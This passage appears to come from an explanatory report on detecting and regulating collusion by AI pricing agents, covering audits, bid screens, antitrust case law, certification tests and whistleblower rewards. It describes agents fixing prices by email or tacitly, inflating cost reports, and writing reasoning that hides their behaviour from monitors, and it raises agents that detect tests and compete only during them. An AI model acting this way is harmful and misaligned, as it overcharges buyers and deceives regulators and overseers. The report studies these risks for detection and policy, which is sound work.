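This caution can make an honest seller look guilty. Suppose the first seller charges the competitive price of 0.50 while its rival charges 0.55, and the first seller serves 40 per cent of customers. Because the seller has never tried 0.55, the auditor knows only that its sales at that price cannot exceed its sales at 0.50. The auditor therefore assumes that the seller could have earned up to 0.179 per customer at 0.55, compared with the 0.159 it did earn. The seller appears to have a regret of 0.02, more than three times that of the colluding seller in the table. It can clear itself by trying 0.55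 often enough to show that its sales fall.

A program that sets bad prices also has high regret, even if it never colludes. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain. The argument is weaker for a small firm using a general-purpose language model, which may set bad prices by mistake.

The audit can miss collusion if the auditor does not know the seller's cost. In the last column of the table, 0.60 is the most profitable of the four prices at a cost of 0.26. An auditor who considered any cost up to 0.3 plausible would therefore find no regret at the collusive price. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learning sellers reached prices above the competitive level. The audit detected high regret when it used a narrow, accurate range of costs, but not when the range extended far above the true cost.

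As a partial remedy, they suggest requiring vendors of pricing software to log the cost that each client enters. An auditor could then check prices against the logged costs, but would still need to know whether those costs were true.

### Reading messages and reasoning

Messages can be much more direct evidence of collusion than prices. When one seller proposes that all three ask 102, as in the chat experiment described earlier, an investigator does not have to infer an agreement from a statistical pattern and can check the prices to see whether the others followed the proposal. But buyers seldom have access to messages between suppliers, and a log from one system omits anything the agents sent through another.

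Agents' private notes can reveal more than their messages, as they did in the negotiations Liang and Xu studied, but the notes may not reflect what determined a price. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, changing an agent's written plan had only a small effect on its next price.

In the metals market run by Agrawal and colleagues, sellers who could not exchange messages still showed some tendency to coordinate in their reasoning, but after about ten rounds their asking prices were no longer above the assumed competitive level. A monitor that read only the reasoning might have accused sellers whose prices were ordinary. Conversely, an agent can keep its price high without mentioning its rivals in its notes.

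Investigators often use another model to read and label the text, and it may share the agents' blind spots. Investigators could find its mistakes by comparing its labels with those of several people who do not know which agents could communicate.

An authority could also run the agent in a test market and see whether its bids change when only its rival does.

Hartline and colleagues point out that such tests can cover only a small share of the situations an agent will face, and that software can behave differently in a test, as Volkswagen's emissions scandal showed. A test can therefore reveal collusion but cannot rule it out. Reading the program helps even less when a large neural network makes the decisions.

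### Checking a reported cost after the work

The buyer can check for a false cost report by comparing the reported cost with invoices, wage records and machine hours after the supplier finishes the job. In the earlier contract that paid cost plus 10 per cent, a supplier with a cost of 60 gained 16.5 by reporting 75. If the buyer audits one job in ten and recovers the overpayment whenever it finds one, it also needs a fine of at least 148.5 to make the lie unprofitable on average. If it audits half the jobs, a fine of 16.5 is enough.

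Audits can also be wrong, because honest accountants can disagree about how much of the cost of a shared machine or office to assign to one job. Suppose the audited cost differs from the true cost by a random error with a standard deviation of 5. If the buyer penalises only reports that exceed the audited cost by more than 10, it will wrongly penalise about 2 per cent of honest suppliers. If the true cost is 60, it will catch a supplier that reports 75 about 84 per cent of the time, but one that reports 65 only about 16 per cent of the time.

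A supplier that reports a cost before starting work can also make an honest mistake, such as reporting 75 because it expects hard ground and then finishing the job for 60. The buyer should therefore compare reported and actual costs over several jobs. If honest forecasts miss by 10 in either direction on a typical job, the average error over 20 jobs should usually be within about 4.5 of zero. An average overstatement of 8 would be suspicious, although it could come from a poor forecasting method rather than lying.

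The agent's log can help separate these explanations. If the principal entered a cost of 60 and the agent reported 75, the agent introduced the error. If the principal entered 75, the buyer has to look at the supplier's accounts to check that figure. Even accurate accounts show only what the supplier spent. Under a cost-plus contract, a supplier may spend more than the job requires because the buyer pays for it.

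### Comparing suppliers with one another

A buyer that cannot inspect suppliers' accounts can compare the costs that similar suppliers report. Suppose five suppliers report costs of 61, 62, 63, 64 and 78 for the same length of road. The buyer has reason to question the last report, though that supplier may have to bring its crew from further away. A fair comparison adjusts for such differences, so the buyer needs data on distance, materials, wages and the condition of the road.

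As with yardstick competition, the comparison fails if all the suppliers inflate their reports together. If each adds 15, the gaps between the reports are unchanged, so the last supplier is still the only one that looks unusual. Collecting more reports from the same group would not reveal the inflation.

If copies of one model make the same mistake about a job, they can cause the same problem without any intent to deceive. Perhaps unrelated models can too.

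The buyer therefore needs a benchmark that the suppliers do not influence. It could use material prices and wages, costs in another region, or an engineer's estimate. Bajari and Ye's road data include engineers' estimates for 139 contracts. On average, the winning bid almost exactly equalled the estimate, with a standard deviation of 16 per cent.

With that much variation, a 5 per cent overstatement cannot be detected in a single contract. Over 100 contracts, the standard error of the average falls to 1.6 per cent, so a 5 per cent overstatement in all of them would be noticeable. But an engineer who bases the estimate on earlier bids will carry any inflation in those bids into the benchmark.

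### Correlated bids in Ethereum auctions

Testing bidders one at a time can miss coordination between them. In their July 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues therefore compared pairs of bidders in a real market, the auctions for adding blocks to the Ethereum blockchain. Specialised firms called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have theirs added next. The data cover 24 days, 5,408 auctions, 77,684 bids and 39 bidders.

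Xu and colleagues removed the part of each bid that public information could explain, then calculated the correlation between what remained for each pair of bidders. For a pair that shared 20,000 auctions, a correlation of about 0.03 would be suspicious, even after allowing for the number of pairs, because independent bidders would rarely reach it.

The actual bidders were far more correlated than that. Xu and colleagues first removed pairs they could trace to one operator. They then needed a threshold of 0.81 to flag only 5 per cent of the remaining pairs, which they treated as honest. The threshold fell to 0.50 when they also removed pairs that bid at nearly the same time, because such pairs may share equipment. If some of those pairs were real competitors, 0.50 is too low.

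Observing pairs for longer does not solve the problem. The table tracks the 55 pairs that met in at least 3,000 auctions and shows the correlation that 5 per cent of them exceed.

| Auctions used per pair | If bids were unrelated | In the actual bids |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.89 |

More data reduce chance correlation between bidders but not real correlation, so a screen that assumed bidders were independent would flag ordinary pairs as suspicious with increasing statistical confidence as data accumulated.

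The thresholds depend on which pairs count as honest. Xu and colleagues could not verify which pairs were honest, so they used pairs with no known common operator. If some of these pairs were colluding, the thresholds are too high. Some of the correlation may also come from market information missing from the public data. The range of 0.50 to 0.81 describes this market and should not be used as a standard for road contracts, but it shows why a screen needs a realistic baseline for honest bidding.

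### Counting operators instead of proving a conspiracy

One operator may lawfully bid under several names in this market. Five pairs of names, each pair belonging to a single operator, had correlations of up to 0.992 and rarely overtook each other as the highest bidder. A screen for collusion would flag these pairs first, and Xu and colleagues know of no statistic on bidding behaviour that can distinguish one operator using two names from two operators colluding.

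Correlation is more useful for counting independent decision-makers, the alternative they propose. On one day with 48 bidders, a randomly chosen pair with a shared operator had a higher correlation than a randomly chosen other pair about 95 per cent of the time (AUC 0.951). The AUC estimate is imprecise (95 per cent interval 0.754 to 0.993) because the 24 known shared-operator pairs came from only six operators.

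With a threshold of 0.80, the method found 23 of the 24 known pairs and flagged 5.4 per cent of the others. In a market with 1,000 unrelated pairs, that rate would produce 54 false matches. But some of the apparent errors may be real matches, because Xu and colleagues could identify the operators of only half the bidders.

The table gives the Herfindahl index levels behind the percentage increases mentioned earlier, for one day with 40 bidding names. A bidder's share is how often it had the highest bid, not the share of blocks it sold.

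| How bidders are counted | Number | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each name separately | 40 | 0.066 | 15.3 |
| Names grouped by known operator | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| Names also grouped by similar bidding | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

The second row is more reliable than the third because it uses evidence about who runs each name. Grouping names by bidding behaviour alone can mislead. At one threshold, this method split one operator's five names into different groups and merged two operators that were separate according to the other evidence. Those two operators together accounted for 17.5 per cent of the highest bids.

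An authority that counts independent suppliers instead of looking for a conspiracy doesn't have to prove intent, and a buyer can respond to a low count by inviting more suppliers. But if suppliers are counted by operator, two colluding firms with different owners count as independent. Grouping firms by behaviour may catch them, though it risks counting honest competitors as one supplier.

The evidence also comes from an unusual market, where builders meet thousands of times and do not run language models. Two suppliers that have met in only ten tenders could show a correlation of 0.6 by chance, so their bids are weak evidence of whether one person controls both. A procurement buyer would have to rely more on company registers and declarations of ownership, which do not show whether two separately owned suppliers use the same AI model.

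## Who is liable when an AI agent colludes, and what do authorities require?

Screens can show that suppliers' bids fit a common plan, but high or parallel prices are not illegal in themselves. To punish suppliers as a cartel, a court has to find that they agreed or at least knowingly cooperated. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. The Third Circuit explained in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel pricing software, that all three require some form of agreement. The EU's Article 101 and the UK's Chapter I prohibition also cover "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. Under all these laws, a firm may watch its rivals' prices and respond to them.

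One reason for drawing the line there is practical. A petrol station that matches the price across the road is behaving as competitors normally do. The American lawyer Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court could not sensibly order such a firm to ignore its rivals when setting prices.

Conspirators seldom put their agreement in writing, so US plaintiffs may rely on circumstantial evidence. But parallel prices alone are not enough. The Third Circuit lists three kinds of additional evidence: a motive to fix prices, conduct against the firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy. A regret audit could supply evidence that a seller acted against its own interest.

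If prosecutors or plaintiffs prove that competitors agreed to fix prices or divide markets, a US court rules the agreement illegal without weighing its effects. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), individuals face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and companies face a fine of up to $100 million.

A supplier can submit a false cost report without colluding with a rival, so liability for false reports is a separate matter. In US public contracts, the False Claims Act makes a supplier liable for knowingly submitting a false claim for payment, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A firm that let its agent bill a public buyer for costs that nobody had checked could therefore be liable even if no employee meant to lie.

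### Agents that carry out a human agreement

The law is clearest when people agree to fix prices and use software to do it. The CMA's poster case and the 2015 US prosecution of David Topkins were both of this kind. Topkins agreed prices with rival poster sellers on Amazon and wrote code to apply them, and he pleaded guilty. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* notes that no court has yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms.

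Prosecutors do not expect language models to change much about liability for collusion. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, said in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, that intent depends on what people knew and did, not on who typed the code. The government must prove that the conduct was intentional, but not that the defendant knew it was a crime, and a lawyer's approval is no defence. A manager who tells an agent to stick to a cartel's prices is therefore in the same legal position as one who sets those prices by hand.

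The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors take a similar view, comparing an algorithm to an employee or consultant under the firm's control, so a firm cannot escape liability by saying that the algorithm chose the price. In the UK, the CMA warns of fines of up to 10 per cent of annual turnover, and individuals may face disqualification as directors or criminal conviction.

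### Rivals that share one pricing tool

When rivals get prices from the same vendor, lawyers compare the arrangement to a wheel. The vendor is the hub, its contracts with the firms are the spokes, and an agreement among the firms would be the rim. A vendor contract, such as one between a hotel and a software company, is ordinary business, so US price-fixing cases usually depend on whether the firms agreed with each other.

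Two US appeals courts have ruled on hotels that used pricing software from the same vendor, Cendyn. The Ninth Circuit ruled first, in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (August 2025). Both courts decided only whether the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue.

| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' confidential data | No allegation that the software pooled it | Software allegedly processed each hotel's data along with its rivals' |
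| Alleged rate of following recommendations | 90% | 90% |
| Question on appeal | Do the separate licences restrain trade? | Did the hotels agree with one another? |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Dismissal reversed |

The Third and Ninth Circuits answered different questions, though *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes a potential conflict between their rulings. The Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped their appeal on whether the hotels agreed among themselves, so the Ninth Circuit considered only the licences. It also said that rivals who agreed to follow the vendor's recommendations would undoubtedly break the law.

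The Atlantic City case shows that a claim can depend on how a court reads a few words about data. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the lower court found no allegation that the software ran on a common dataset. The appeal judges read the same complaint as saying that the software processed the hotels' non-public data together. According to Alston & Bird (2026), the lower court also relied on the hotels' freedom to set their own final prices and on their adoption of the software over 14 years. Gradual adoption makes an initial secret deal less likely, but firms can join a scheme at different times.

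Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls the ruling the first by a federal appeals court to let claims of algorithmic price-fixing past this stage. Baker McKenzie's *United States* (2026) notes that the ruling does not establish how the software worked or whether any hotel broke the law. Glad said in September 2026 that a criminal case would require proof beyond reasonable doubt of an agreement.

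The Justice Department's November 2025 settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, restricts the data RealPage can use and report. According to Glad's summary, RealPage may use only rental data at least twelve months old and may not report rental prices for areas smaller than a state. A court-appointed monitor oversees compliance. A landlord can infer little from such old, coarse data about what the building next door will charge next month. Morrison Foerster report that another large landlord has since reached a proposed settlement in the same case, and that a court has allowed several states to continue their claims against RealPage and three landlords. These settlements are civil and bind only the companies that sign them.

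California's law AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, is broader in one respect, because it covers pricing algorithms that use competitor data even if the data is not confidential. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. But using one is illegal under the law only as part of a conspiracy, or if the user or distributor coerces someone into adopting its recommendations. The law also makes it easier to start a case, because plaintiffs need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

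In the EU, the leading judgment is *Eturas* (2016), about Lithuanian travel agencies that shared an online booking system. The system's administrator sent the agencies a message saying that it would cap online discounts at 3 per cent, then changed the software to apply the cap. The Court of Justice held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice. An agency could rebut this presumption by publicly objecting, by reporting the cap to the authorities, or with other evidence, such as evidence that it regularly gave larger discounts. Proof that the administrator had sent the message was not enough on its own to show that an agency knew of it.

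Under *Eturas*, a firm can join a concerted practice by staying silent. If a vendor told all its clients that its bidding agent would no longer undercut other clients, a supplier that read the announcement and kept using the agent would risk liability. The European Commission also appears to be pursuing more cases on algorithmic pricing, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Doubles Down on Algorithmic Collusion*.

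The CMA says that a firm may be breaking UK law if it can reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a rival's confidential information, even if nobody has told the firm that it does. Vendors can be liable too, for example if they advise rival firms and use each firm's confidential information to do so. The CMA's investigation into hotels and CoStar may show how far liability extends.

### Agents that coordinate without instructions

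Suppose two firms tell their agents to maximise profit, and the agents then fix prices by email, as some did in the vending simulations. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* assumes that prosecutors could treat such emails as evidence of a conspiracy. That seems likely if a manager read the emails and let the agents continue. If nobody read them, a US court would have to decide whether an agreement between programs counts as a meeting of minds between firms.

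Glad leaves this open, although he says that a leader who knowingly uses a system to do something that would be unlawful to do directly is responsible for it. He also cites a 2023 article by Aslihan Asil and Thomas Wollmann, which concludes that criminal liability is probable when an AI tool communicates with a competitor's pricing manager. The European Commission's comparison with an employee makes liability easier to establish in the EU, because a firm can be responsible for an employee's cartel even if its directors didn't know about it. An unanswered proposal to collude also carries some risk, because the US Federal Trade Commission has long treated such invitations as unfair competition even when the rival does not accept.

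If the agents exchange no messages and only avoid undercutting each other, their conduct is probably lawful in all three jurisdictions. The Ninth Circuit says that even consciously parallel conduct does not violate Section 1, and the same principle protects people who follow a rival's price.

In the UK, the CMA can also open a market investigation and remedy coordination without deciding whether firms reached an understanding. It could, for instance, look at how quickly sellers see one another's prices, which had a large effect on prices in experiments by Bichler and colleagues. Germany's competition authority has had a comparable power since 2023. The European Commission considered one in 2020 but did not adopt it. These investigations are slow, and they are meant to change how a market works rather than punish the firms in it.

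The CMA also suggests that firms stress-test the wording of their prompts and include explicit instructions against collusion. In experiments, some such instructions brought prices close to cost and others raised them. A firm that follows this advice should therefore measure the resulting prices to check whether the instruction worked.

### Copies that share no data

These rules are hardest to apply when every supplier in a market has independently chosen an agent built on the same general-purpose model, the model holds none of the suppliers' confidential data, and the agents never communicate.

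| Rule | What it requires | Likely result for these copies |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1 (US) | An agreement between rivals | Lawful without further evidence of an agreement |
| RealPage settlement | Limits on one company's use of rental data | Does not apply |
| AB 325 (California) | A common tool using competitor data, plus conspiracy or coercion | May count as a common tool, but lawful without the rest |
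| Article 101 (EU) and Chapter I (UK) | An agreement or concerted practice | Lawful without contact or knowing cooperation |
| Market investigation (UK) | A feature of the market that harms competition | Possible remedies, but no finding of a cartel |

*Gibson* is the closest precedent, since the hotels bought the software independently and the plaintiffs did not allege that it shared the hotels' data. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that getting advice from the same source does not reduce the incentive to compete. Customers can still pay high prices even if that is true. In Cao and Hu's model, a seller that follows the shared advice could earn more by always charging the low price, but the sellers do not act on that incentive.

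It is unclear whether pricing agents built on the same general-purpose model meet AB 325's definition of a shared pricing method that uses competitor data. The model itself may not contain a rival's prices, but a pricing agent usually receives them in its prompt. A court could treat the model and prompt together as a method that uses competitor data, or it could decide that two firms with different prompts are not using the same method. The definition would matter little without a conspiracy or coercion.

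The assumption that the model holds no confidential data also needs checking. Glad notes that most AI providers train on user inputs by default, according to their published terms. If rivals know that their confidential figures will shape one another's recommendations, he says, the model could become the hub of a conspiracy. In September he told companies to find out what data goes into a tool, where its outputs go, and whether it pools non-public information from competitors. A firm can answer the last question by checking its contract with the provider, but the contract will not show whether its agent competes with copies of itself.

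### Certifying agents before they set prices

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (August 2026) proposes testing agents in advance, because silent coordination leaves no agreement to prosecute. Authorities would presume that agents that reason in writing before they act will collude, and a firm would have to show that its agent will not before using it to make market decisions.

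The main evidence for the proposal comes from tests of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in the two-seller market that Fish and colleagues used. Each condition had 20 runs of 300 rounds. The agents began with prices close to the competitive level, so high opening prices cannot explain why they ended above it. Fines imposed by another copy of the model lowered the profit-gain index only from 0.44 to 0.39.

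The researchers then tested whether an agent's written reasoning shows that it is colluding. From each round of ten earlier runs, they simulated ten continuations to see whether that round had made future collusion more or less profitable. They took the 50 rounds that moved furthest towards collusion and the 50 that moved furthest towards competition, and calculated how the model's internal activity differed between the two groups. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it wrote made the model collude more, and subtracting the difference made the model compete.

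The profit-gain index ranged from 0.01 to 0.78 depending on how the researchers adjusted the model. A model that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout, and none of the seven models used as judges could track the change in behaviour. This is a serious problem for an authority looking for intent in an agent's notes. But because the researchers altered the model from outside, the test shows only that an agent's reasoning can fail to reflect its behaviour. It does not measure how often this happens in an ordinary agent.

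A certificate would depend on the prices an agent sets and the profits it earns in test markets, against copies of itself and against known competitive and collusive opponents. The agent would have to price close to the competitive level as well as earn low profits, because prices high enough to drive customers away also lead to low profits. The tests would stay off the public internet and change often, so developers could not train a model to pass them. Changing the prompt template or retraining the model would void the certificate.

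That last condition fits the evidence that small changes in wording can affect prices a lot, but meeting it would be expensive. A certificate for one product and prompt would be fairly reliable but soon out of date, while one for a whole model would cover uses that nobody had tested. An agent might also recognise the test and compete only during it. The proposal suggests looking for signs of this in the model's internal activity, since the written reasoning may not reveal it.

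One objection is that collusion in the laboratory is an artefact of simple markets. The proposal argues that this objection would rule out any simulation, and that nobody can measure collusive profit directly in real markets because demand is unknown. It adds that real markets have features that help collusion, such as familiar rivals and predictable seasons. These arguments are only partly convincing, because in the experiments by Bichler and colleagues a different opponent could remove almost all of the price increase. A test market can therefore greatly overstate the risk in a particular real one. This supports testing against many opponents, as the proposal recommends, but it weakens the case for presuming that every reasoning agent colludes.

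That presumption weakens further because the effect of instructions not to collude depends on the model. In the proposal's experiments, these instructions worked better on GPT-5.4 than on the small DeepSeek model.

Another objection is that the law should not hold software to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully follow one another's prices. The proposal's answer is that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people only because it is hard to sustain and almost impossible to verify, and that AI agents remove the difficulty of sustaining it. Turner's practical concern also has less force for software, because an authority can require a firm to use a version of an agent that has priced competitively in tests, whereas a judge cannot tell a manager to forget a rival's price. A stricter standard for agents would still have an odd result, since a manager could lawfully copy the agent's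 strategy by hand.

The proposal is for posted prices. To test agents in sealed tenders, an authority would have to assign them private costs, compare their bids with those of independent bidders, and decide how much bidding error to allow.

### Rewards for firms and people who report

Authorities learn of many cartels from companies that took part in them. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has offered leniency to the first company that reports a cartel and cooperates, protecting the company and its cooperating employees from criminal conviction. The European Commission and the CMA also reward early reports, and the CMA recently extended its leniency policy to firms that exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm.

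Whistleblower rewards now give individuals a reason to report collusion before their employers do. In January 2026, the US Justice Department paid its first antitrust whistleblower reward, $1 million for information about rigged online auctions of used vehicles. The CMA offers up to £250,000. Glad expects such rewards to matter more for algorithms because engineers, data scientists and the vendor's sales staff may all know how a tool works, while a traditional cartel might involve only a few executives. He advises firms to request a marker, which holds their place in the queue for leniency, before they finish an internal investigation.

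These programmes depend on someone recognising an offence. A firm can report emails in which its agent agreed prices with a rival, but if it notices only that its agent and a rival's agent rarely undercut each other, it may have nothing to confess, because that conduct is probably legal.

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the agents themselves. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins a group, and an agent that reports collusion receives a reward from the deposits of those it exposes. To discourage false accusations, a reporter must also put down a deposit, which it loses if the report proves invalid. Encryption hides the reporter's identity, and a program on a blockchain pays the reward at a cost of about $0.30. In simulations and physical tests, the scheme led members to betray colluding groups, and the groups performed nearly as well as one without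 collusion.

The tests used agents that control machines such as robots, not suppliers, but the five-supplier example shows what a tender would need. A complete ring gives each member an extra 8 per auction on average. If the tender recurs every year and the interest rate is 10 per cent, membership is worth 88 today. If the buyer takes a deposit of 30 from each supplier and pays a successful reporter the other four deposits, the reporter receives 120, which is more than staying in the ring is worth.

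The ring can respond by requiring members to post security with it, a tactic that Liu and colleagues anticipate. If a member would forfeit 40 to the ring for reporting it, reporting costs that member 128, and staying silent is again more profitable. The buyer would then need deposits of more than 32, and larger deposits may keep small honest suppliers out of the tender.

The scheme also needs an honest manager who can verify reports, and agents that decide independently and respond to rewards. Copies of the same agent might all report at once or all stay silent. More importantly, a supplier's agent works for a firm that may profit from the ring. Unless the reward goes to that firm and exceeds what it earns from the ring, the firm has an incentive to tell its agent not to report.
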